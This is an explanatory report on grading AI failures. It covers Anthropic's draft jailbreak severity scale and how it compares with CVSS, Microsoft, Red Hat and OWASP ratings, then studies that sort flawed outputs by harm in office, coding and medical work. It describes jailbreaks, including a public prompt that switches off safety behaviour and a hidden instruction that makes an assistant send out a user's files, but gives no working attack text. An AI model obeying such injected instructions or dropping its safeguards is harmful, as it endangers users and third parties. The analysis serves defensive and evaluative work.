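| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do it | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
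| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Two of the axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns skill in attacking computers, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week but produces something new to professional hackers would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

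Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 200 flaws in a program and only three are real, the list doesn't help an attacker much unless they can tell which three, and that takes the expertise the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic therefore lowers the score when a technique produces many false alarms.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This rule works as a gate, a condition that can set the whole score to zero.

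Addition may seem an odd way to combine these things, since a widely known jailbreak that achieves nothing is still harmless. It makes more sense if each score is roughly a logarithm, and Anthropic does call its scale logarithmic in spirit. Suppose every extra point, on any axis, meant three times as much of the thing measured. Adding points would then be the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, because

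3^*a* × 3^*b* × 3^*c* × 3^*d* = 3^(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

Multiplication suits the problem, because a technique that works on three times as many targets and reaches three times as many attackers could cause about nine times the damage. It also explains the gate, since a gain of zero makes the whole product zero, while a sum would need a special rule to produce that result. The main weakness is the assumption that a point is worth the same on every axis. Anthropic's draft gives no evidence for this, and evidence would be hard to obtain without a record of jailbreaks and the harm they led to.

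If the assumption is wrong, two very different findings can end up with the same total. One jailbreak might have a capability gain of 4 but work on only a single vulnerability, take some skill to use and be secret, for a score of 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. Another might give attackers only a little help but be broader and easier to find, for a score of 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the first jailbreak's vulnerability is in software that half the world's hospitals use, few people would call the two equally serious.

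In cases like this, Anthropic lets assessors raise the provisional level. They can do so when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with another open finding.

Assessors may not lower the level. When the company doing the rating also sells the model, this rule prevents anyone from talking an embarrassing result down after the scores are in. But an assessor who wants a lower result can still give 1 instead of 2 for breadth, and an outsider will struggle to object without seeing the evidence. The rule also means that a jailbreak whose total overstates the danger stays overrated. For a safety program, overrating is probably a better mistake than underrating, provided it doesn't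 happen so often that people stop taking the higher levels seriously.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a well-known attack on databases) taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. The model's safeguards might have been expected to stop both, but stopping the SQL injection demonstration would have protected nobody.

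Many bypasses may be like the second example, because Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Someone who rewords a blocked question about fixing a known bug and gets an answer has bypassed the safeguard, but has only obtained help that Anthropic would have been willing to give.

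Discoverability is harder to reconcile with the idea of severity as the harm a failure would cause. A technique scores 0 on that axis if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the score rises when somebody posts it on a forum, even though the technique itself hasn't changed. The final level is therefore closer to a measure of risk, which combines harm with likelihood. A government may want to know the risk, but assessors then have to date their ratings and revise them when a secret technique becomes public.

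### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the free logging software Log4j, which is built into a great many Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. If the model does this in December 2021, when no other tool can, the jailbreak is severe because it gives attackers something they could not otherwise get. The same behaviour today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

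CVSS gives a different result because it rates the flaw itself. Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, since an unpatched server is as easy to break into now as it was then. That rating suits someone who runs such a server and needs to know how dangerous the flaw is. A chatbot's operator needs to know how much the chatbot adds to that danger.

Measuring what the model adds is a form of the counterfactual test. If the developer corrected the failure by making the model refuse to look for Log4Shell, an attacker today would run a scanner and get the same outcome, so the failure is superficial.

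But, as with the tenant's two errors, the test can mislead when any one of several causes is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose five companies' models can all be jailbroken into finding a certain kind of flaw, and no other tool can find it. Each company can truthfully say that attackers could use the other four models, so each scores its own jailbreak at zero and nobody fixes anything, although fixing all five would take the capability away from attackers. This problem hardly matters for Log4Shell, because scanners are legitimate tools that defenders need. It matters much more when the baseline is other models whose safeguards have also failed.

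The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) compares fixed and moving baselines but doesn't choose between them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline adapts to changing conditions, but it may allow a gradual rise in risk, which the report calls "risk creep".

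One remedy would be to report both a jailbreak's gain over what is available today and its gain over a baseline frozen at some earlier date. A score of zero on the first and a high score on the second would mean that what is available had become more dangerous since that date, even if this model had not caused the change.

The choice of baseline would also have affected the outcome of the Fable 5 dispute. If less capable models could reproduce everything in the Amazon demonstration, the capability gain was zero or close to it, and the jailbreak that led to a worldwide suspension would probably have rated CJS-0 or CJS-1. Anthropic thus proposed a scale whose most important criterion favoured its own side of the dispute. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, and it is hard to see how a scale could do without it, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to choose the baseline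 and run the comparison.

### Red Hat, OWASP and what falls between the scales

Red Hat, which distributes open-source software and AI models, uses four levels. A flaw is Critical if an attacker can easily exploit it, without any action by the user, to read, change or delete other users' data or to take privileged actions on their behalf. It is Important if the exploit requires the user to do something. These two levels are nearly the same as Microsoft's rule for prompt injection.

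A Moderate rating covers flaws that could make the model unavailable or let an attacker steal other users' data from it. A Low rating covers attacks that corrupt the model through further training, so that it may later produce wrong or malicious output.

The Low category shows the danger of rating flaws by type, because it doesn't distinguish between a corrupted model that gets film trivia wrong and one that gets drug doses wrong. If somebody corrupted a model in this way so that it multiplied children's doses by ten, the flaw would still be Low as the table is worded, below one that takes the model offline for an afternoon. Red Hat may have in mind that such an attack is difficult, or that a customer would notice the change.

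Red Hat also keeps its ratings fixed. A rating doesn't change if someone later publishes code that exploits the flaw, because the company rates the flaw's potential, not the current threat. On the discoverability axis of Anthropic's scale, the rating can change with the current threat. Changeable ratings are more useful for deciding what to do this week, but harder to look up and compare.

Red Hat's scale excludes harmful content because the company considers it a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Five hypothetical findings show what each of the three schemes covers.

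| Finding | Microsoft | Red Hat | Anthropic's CJS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant send out a user's files, with no click | Critical | Critical | Outside the scale |
| The same, but the user must click | Important | Important | Outside the scale |
| A chatbot reveals its system prompt | Not a vulnerability | No entry | Outside the scale |
| A jailbreak yields attack code that no other tool can write | Content: in scope, no severity | Safety issue, unrated | Up to CJS-4 |
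| A chatbot gives a parent a tenfold dose | No clear category | At most a safety issue, unrated | Outside the scale |

Microsoft and Red Hat agree closely on cases where an attacker harms another user through the product, the situation software security has always dealt with. Neither assigns a severity when an attacker uses the model to harm someone elsewhere, though Anthropic's draft covers some of those cases. None of the three has a severity level for the last row, where an honest user gets a bad answer, even though most chatbot users are far more likely to meet that failure than any of the others.

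OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, is developing a broader scale called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8, which gives numerical scores based on severity and exploitability and comes with an interactive calculator. The scale's scope includes model manipulation, corrupted training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals, but its first target is a list of core security risks in AI agents. Because AIVSS is mainly about security, graders would still need a separate method for rating ordinary wrong answers.

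### Would a common scale help?

The argument for a common scale starts from the premise that jailbreaks are not going away. Resilient Cyber cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. If so, a report that someone has jailbroken a model isn't very informative. Governments and customers need to know how bad the jailbreak is, and they can't compare two companies' answers if each defines "critical" differently. According to the newsletter, software security had the same problem before CVSS, when people wasted effort translating between incompatible ratings.

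A published scale would also help researchers who report problems. Gleave, the author of *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Even FAR.AI finds that the companies listen but contest severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. With a shared scale, the two sides could identify the axis on which their scores differ and look at the evidence for that score, though the company still wouldn't be obliged to fix anything.

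Resilient Cyber argues that a rating system run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP run it. So far the work has moved from one company to a group of companies. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that overlap heavily with Anthropic's.

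CVSS has many critics, and much of their criticism would also apply to a jailbreak scale built like it. One complaint is that the formula assigns numbers to the assessor's answers, which are categories such as "low" and "high", and combines them into a score with a decimal place. Requiring a user to click can lower the score from 9.8 to 8.8, but nobody can say how many stolen files or how much lost money that difference represents. Two assessors may also answer the questions differently for the same flaw, and changing the formula can't fix that.

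A more practical complaint is that organisations use the CVSS severity score to choose which flaws to fix, which it can't do on its own. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, which found that choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A flaw's risk also depends on whether attackers actually use it, which even an accurate severity score can fail to predict.

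Security teams have responded by adding other tools. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work a CVSS-based strategy needs. A third method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to a decision. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based rules for federal agencies with SSVC.

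Jailbreaks have no established counterpart to EPSS, and outsiders would find it difficult to build one because the best evidence of which techniques attackers use is probably in the AI companies' own logs. Anthropic's axes for discoverability and ease of weaponization are reasonable substitutes for that evidence, but criminals may still ignore a technique that is public and easy to use.

The draft also leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber compares a chatbot that answers customers' questions with an agent that can change a company's production systems by itself. The same jailbreak might produce an embarrassing transcript in the first and shut down the business in the second. The company that built the model can't rate that difference because it doesn't know how every customer has set the model up. Each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own systems,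 and most probably won't, according to Resilient Cyber, because most never did it for CVSS.

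## What appears when failed outputs are sorted by severity?

Several research teams have rated failures in which an honest user gets a bad answer, which the security scales have no level for. The teams take work that a grader has marked down, or errors that a reader has found, and ask how much damage each one would do. Their studies cover office work, software and medicine.

### Why experts preferred the human's work

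For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI asked experienced professionals to turn pieces of their own work into tasks for AI models. The tasks cover 44 occupations, from nurses to film editors, and take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, shown on the team's 2026 conference poster, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to produce an illustrated PDF guide to booking accommodation for new members.

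For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's. They weren't told which was which, though some could probably guess because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts spent more than an hour on each comparison on average and explained their choices in writing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent.

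When Patwardhan and colleagues revised their paper for a 2026 conference, they dropped their conclusion that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors and that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mainly because they didn't follow instructions. That conclusion had made GPT-5's losses look largely cosmetic, but the figures they added contradict it. The table groups those figures under three headings, as percentages of all samples from each model.

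| Reason for preferring the human's work | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Not following instructions | 8.5 | 23.4 | 10.0 | 22.6 |
| Formatting errors | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 9.0 |

Instructions were the main problem for all four models, including GPT-5. But formatting accounted for a larger share of GPT-5's labelled failures (32 percent) than of the other models' (18 to 26 percent), which supports a weaker version of the original claim.

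The figures are incomplete because, according to the original paper, the team left the label blank when an expert's reasoning was unclear. The three reasons together cover 18 percent of GPT-5's samples, but it failed to win about 61 percent. Factual errors may also be more common than they look, because an expert who overlooked a wrong number couldn't give it as a reason.

The headings are also a poor guide to severity. "Formatting errors" includes files that nobody could use, however good their contents, and these made up 0.8 percent of GPT-5's samples. "Not following instructions" includes leaving out a chart the client asked for, which could ruin a presentation or make no difference.

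### How bad were GPT-5's losses?

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the occupation to rate GPT-5's work on a subset of the tasks it had lost, to find out how much the losses mattered. The paper gives only a combined figure for bad and catastrophic work (about 29 percent), so the middle two percentages below come from subtraction.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
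| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it | about 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was better | about 48% |
| Model better | The second expert preferred GPT-5's work | about 23% |

At a win rate of 39 percent, GPT-5 fails to win 61 comparisons out of 100. If the same proportions apply to all 61 (which ignores ties), about 2 outputs would be catastrophic and 16 unfit for use. Another 29 would be usable but not as good as the professional's work, and in the other 14 a second expert would have preferred GPT-5's output. All 61 count equally in the win rate. A manager who wants drafts for an experienced colleague to polish could accept the 29, but would want to read the 2 catastrophic ones before deciding anything.

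The catastrophic level is broader than it sounds, since its examples include insulting a customer as well as a wrong diagnosis and advice to commit fraud. An insult can lose a sale, but it is rarely as serious as a wrong diagnosis. The paper doesn't report how many catastrophic ratings were for tone.

The experts rated only GPT-5's losses for severity. A polished report that beat the human's might still contain a dangerous mistake that the first expert missed. Nobody rated the professionals' work for severity either, so we don't know whether 2 catastrophic results in 100 is worse than a client would get from a person.

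The 23 percent who preferred GPT-5's work is roughly what we would expect from how often the experts disagreed elsewhere. Two experts grading the same piece of work agreed 71 percent of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Second opinions would presumably have overturned some of GPT-5's wins too, so these reversals don't justify raising its score. OpenAI's automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, and less often when it graded OpenAI's more capable models.

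Severity also matters for the paper's estimate of how much money a model can save. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. This was 1.18 times cheaper than working alone on tasks that cost $361 on average, saving about $55 per task. They note that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If the reviewer missed one such mistake in every 200 tasks, and each cost more than about $11,000, the saving would be gone.

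### Fixing the formatting

Many of GPT-5's formatting errors were obvious, so Patwardhan and colleagues tried to remove them with a better prompt. They told the model to turn each page or slide into an image and inspect it for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. They also warned it that "Every formatting error is a MAJOR ISSUE".

Before the change, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares, and afterwards none did. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

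Some of GPT-5's 5-point gain may have come from more complete or more accurate work rather than better formatting. The team also prompted GPT-5 to check its work against the instructions, and made other changes in the same experiment, such as having it produce four versions and pick the best. Nobody repeated the severity ratings afterwards, so the 5 points could consist entirely of usable work that became slightly better.

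Win rates have risen a great deal since then. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported these shares of wins or ties on GDPval:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 therefore lost only about 15 comparisons in 100, a large improvement, but that figure doesn't show whether the worst failures also became rarer. If catastrophic results had stayed at 2 in 100 while milder losses fell, their share of all losses would have risen from 3 percent to about 13 percent, and the overall loss rate would be the same.

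### What automated tests and maintainers reject

Programmers can check code with automated tests, but a person usually decides whether to use it. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of test results and human decisions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model proposes a change to the code, and tests determine whether the change works.

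METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. Most of the models' changes had passed the tests, and the projects had accepted the human-written ones years before.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human-written changes. Some of the rejections may have happened because the problems were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks. But on average they thought the human changes were about 90 percent of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches.

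METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68 percent, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment.

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason. From least to most serious, the three reasons were:

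- poor code quality, such as code that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions
- damage to other code in the project
- failure of the core function, meaning that the change doesn't solve the problem or has bugs.

The 24-point gap reflects serious failures that the tests missed, as well as untidy code. Some maintainers rejected changes for style alone, but they also found changes that had passed every test and still didn't fix the problem, or that fixed it and broke something else.

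Sorting the rejections also shows more clearly how the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more core failures among the code changes that passed. The acceptance rate was nearly the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the newer model's code changes were better, because many that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Most of the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from better code quality.

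The study covers only three projects, and its newest model dates from 2025. Each model had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR doesn't conclude that models are unable to write acceptable code. Another reason to record why a change was rejected is that a model that fails on conventions might need only one round of comments, while one that has misunderstood the problem may have to start again.

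### Medical advice that leaves something out

Physicians can rate an error by the harm it might do to a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) describes an evaluation of 100 cases, built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Each case has ten variants, which change details that shouldn't affect the advice.

For every case, the team listed tests, drugs, referrals and other actions that a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9:

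| Rating | Type of error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild |
| 4–6 | Neither, because the action is of uncertain value | None assigned |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate |
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe |

An AI judge then compared each model's advice with the list. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe. Otherwise it dropped one level.

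In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead, with drugs beforehand, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, although its precautions might make it look more careful.

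Across 20 general-purpose models and four specialist medical tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, which readers can easily miss.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues worked out what would happen if the doctor received no advice and did nothing. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than following any model's advice. So even the worst model's advice could be better than none, although a doctor who would otherwise have waited for a specialist might still be worse off with it.

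These percentages probably overstate how often patients would come to harm. The AI judge often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without saying so. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The figures describe what could happen if somebody treated the answer as a complete plan.

The severity of an error in the output is only a rough guide to the harm that reaches the patient, partly because doctors don't always use the advice they get. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. They did better when they could consult GPT-5.4, but left out many of the appropriate recommendations it gave them.

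Wu and colleagues also combined the errors into an overall score, giving each mild error a weight of 1, each moderate error 8 and each severe error 24. They chose these weights because the resulting ranking of the models was stable. Nobody had measured whether one severe error does as much harm as 24 mild ones.

### Errors in AI-written medical records

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In the summer of 2024, physicians at the University of California, Davis checked 356 drafts from their own clinics and rated each type of error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected).

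| Type of error | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 64 | 7 |
| Made something up | 41 | 9 |
| Misreported or misattributed something from the visit | 33 | 5 |
| Could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, but invented statements were about twice as likely to be serious (22 percent against 11 percent). The numbers are small, so the difference may not appear in a larger sample, but it is plausible. A doctor who reads an invented instruction to start a patient on aspirin may act on it, while a missing remark will often do no harm if the doctor remembers the visit or asks again.

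Of the 356 notes, 19 (5.3 percent) contained an error rated 4 or 5. The mildest errors included an irrelevant remark about whether a patient could use a computer. One of the serious errors was an instruction the doctor never gave, to start aspirin for ankle pain.

Taylor and colleagues also gave each note a quality score from 0 to 4, which partly hides how severe its errors were. Each of the four types of error takes off 0.2 points per level of severity. A note whose only error is rated 5 therefore scores 3.0, while a note with three different types of error, each rated 2, scores 2.8, although none of its errors is serious. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least 8 of the 19 notes with a serious error scored 3 or more.

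The company that supplied the software measured how many words the doctors changed. In the 960 notes with this information, they changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 143 notes untouched. This gives some idea of how closely they were checking, but not of whether they caught the errors that mattered, because correcting a tenfold dose takes one edit, the same as replacing "maybe" with "perhaps".

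*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger check of AI-written notes by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47 percent of them. According to the citing paper, 44 percent of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is twice the share of inventions that the Davis physicians rated as serious, but the threshold was lower, because an error can affect treatment without putting anyone in serious danger.

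Studies like these are still fairly unusual. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that research on this software has focused on the time it saves, and they call for systematic measurement of harm. They mention a project in which experts rated most AI drafts as good but judged that about one in six pre-anaesthetic assessments would worsen clinical decisions.

### Were the graders distracted by presentation?

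One explanation for GPT-5's formatting losses is that attractive documents distracted the experts from the content. Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly good at layout and did best overall, although GPT-5 made slightly fewer factual errors. But Claude also followed instructions slightly more often than GPT-5, so it may have deserved to do better regardless of layout.

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians in San Francisco reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them.

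| | AI-written | Doctor-written |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers rated the two kinds of summary about equally good overall and liked them equally well, even though the AI's had more errors and more than twice the potential for harm. The tidy writing may have swayed them. But the potential for harm was low for both kinds, and only one of the AI's summaries reached the level at which a patient might suffer permanent harm, so a busy doctor could reasonably accept a few more small errors in return for a summary that is quicker to read. Whether or not the reviewers were mistaken, the overall ratings alone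 would have hidden the difference in errors and potential harm.

The other explanation is that poor presentation causes real problems for whoever has to use the work. A black square in a financial report may cover a number. Even if it covers nothing, somebody has to remove it before the report goes to a client. Maintainers who reject clumsy code are often the ones who would have to repair it later. If tidying the code would change their decision, its untidiness isn't superficial, although it may still be much less serious than a bug.

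That reasoning needs a limit, or every flaw that loses a mark would count as consequential simply because it changed the grader's decision. The relevant decision is the one made by the person who would use the work. By that standard, many of GPT-5's losses look mild, since the second group of experts considered about half of the losing outputs usable.

GDPval doesn't show which explanation is right. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded why experts preferred the human's work and how bad GPT-5's losses were, but didn't report how bad the losses were for each reason. If nearly all the formatting losses were "acceptable but subpar", the first experts might still have been right to prefer the human's version. If many were "bad", the formatting had made the work unusable. The better prompt doesn't help decide between the explanations, because cleaner documents should win more often under both.

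Still, the experts had the source files, spent more than an hour on each comparison and knew the work, so it seems unlikely that appearance alone explains most of their choices. They judged which piece of work was better, and a neater layout is a good reason to prefer one of two otherwise equal reports. But when their answers are added up, a report that lost because of a crooked table counts as much as one that lost because of a wrong diagnosis. Asking the experts how long it would take to make the losing work usable would help separate the two, since a crooked table might take five minutes to fix and a report built on the wrong data might take all day.

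## Do human graders give too much weight to style, tone and length?

A neat layout can be a good reason to prefer one report to another, as it may have been for the experts who graded GDPval, but not to believe that the report's figures are right. When one visible quality influences people's ratings of other qualities, psychologists call it the halo effect. A grader who marks a report down for crooked tables is judging its layout, but if they also assume, without checking, that the numbers are wrong, they are showing a halo effect.

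### Essay markers and a rubric

Researchers have looked for this effect in school essays since at least the 1920s. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, summarise several experiments in which neat handwriting or correct spelling raised the marks for identical content. In one from 1966, markers told to score content alone still often gave lower marks to essays with errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation.

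A rubric should help, because it makes markers score the content separately and limits the points they can deduct for spelling. Rezaei and Lovorn tested this with two essays they had prepared on economic globalisation. The first was elegantly written but did not properly answer the question and cited no sources. The second answered every part of the question and cited sources, but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 university students each marked one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that gave only 10 points for writing mechanics.

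| Markers | Polished essay that missed the question | Full answer with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Education students, no rubric | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Education students, rubric | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Business students, no rubric | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Business students, rubric | 58.4 | 59.2 |

The rubric made the grading slightly worse in both groups. Among the education students, many of whom were already teachers, it increased the polished essay's lead from 6.8 points to 9.5. Among the business students, it almost eliminated the full answer's 5.3-point lead. Marks for the same essay also varied more with the rubric.

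The scores for each criterion show where the points went. Across all the markers, the polished essay finished about 9.4 points ahead, and only 2.5 of those came from mechanics. It also scored higher for dealing with the goals and implications of globalisation, which the other essay covered better. Markers gave it an average of 8.7 points out of 15 for its sources, although it had none. That is the clearest sign of a halo effect, because anyone can count citations. (These averages include 287 markings of the polished essay, far more than the 156 students in the two groups that marked it, and Rezaei and Lovorn don't explain the difference.)

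We can't tell from the experiment how many points the 20 errors took off the essay's mark, because nobody marked a corrected copy. The students also had no training with this rubric and had already marked the essay once without it. Some may have used the rubric to justify the mark they had in mind.

### Planted errors in chatbot answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. It wrote a correct answer of about 100 words to each question, and versions with deliberate factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. It also wrote a version of each at half the length. Wu and Aji checked the answers and edited them where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions.

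Three kinds of judge then chose the better of two answers or called a tie: 377 crowdworkers, 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts, and GPT-4 itself. A second AI judge, Claude-1, gave a ranking broadly similar to GPT-4's. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their results are less precise.

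Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points by winning. If one kind of answer is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins, with a tie counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The table shows how many points each flaw cost compared with the correct 100-word answer.

| Flaw | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
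| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 |

When crowdworkers graded, several major errors lowered an answer's score by 66 points, which means they would pick the correct answer over it only about 59 percent of the time. The experts would pick the correct answer 83 percent of the time, and GPT-4 would pick it 97 percent of the time.

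Wu and Aji attribute this to crowdworkers not checking facts unless an error is glaring, but some of these errors were glaring. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, and another remedy was "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Inattention probably contributed too. The workers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and careless choices pull all the ratings towards the same value.

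But carelessness alone would shrink the penalties for every flaw, so it can't explain why the crowdworkers penalised a short answer almost twice as heavily as a badly wrong one. The experts penalised the badly wrong answer more heavily than the short one, and they ranked answers with major errors well below ungrammatical ones. The paper's general conclusion, that judges prefer answers with factual errors to short or ungrammatical ones, therefore holds for the experts only when the answer had a single minor error. Such errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and it may be quite reasonable to prefer an answer with one of them to an ungrammatical answer.

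GPT-4 was much better than the crowdworkers at telling true from false, but it penalized bad grammar even more heavily than major factual errors. It would have chosen a fluent answer full of false advice over an accurate one in broken English about 63 percent of the time. Wu and Aji found that its explanations sometimes identified the factual errors even when it chose the longer, wrong answer over the short, correct one.

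A grader who misses an error can give the same score as one who notices it but gives it too little weight. The first needs more time, knowledge or help with checking, while the second needs different instructions. Wu and Aji tried changing the instructions by asking for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4 then rated ungrammatical answers 224 points higher for accuracy than answers with major errors, but still 182 points lower than well-written correct answers. Neither the ungrammatical nor the well-written answers contained factual errors, so language still affected GPT-4's accuracy ratings. Separate judgements did little for the crowdworkers, who rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963).

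### What persuades people that a wrong answer is right

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied why people miss errors by watching 12 programmers compare answers to real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and one from a person. Both answers appeared in the same fonts and text format, but five participants still named an answer's format or look as a reason for their preferences. Participants could run the code and search most of the web, but they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average.

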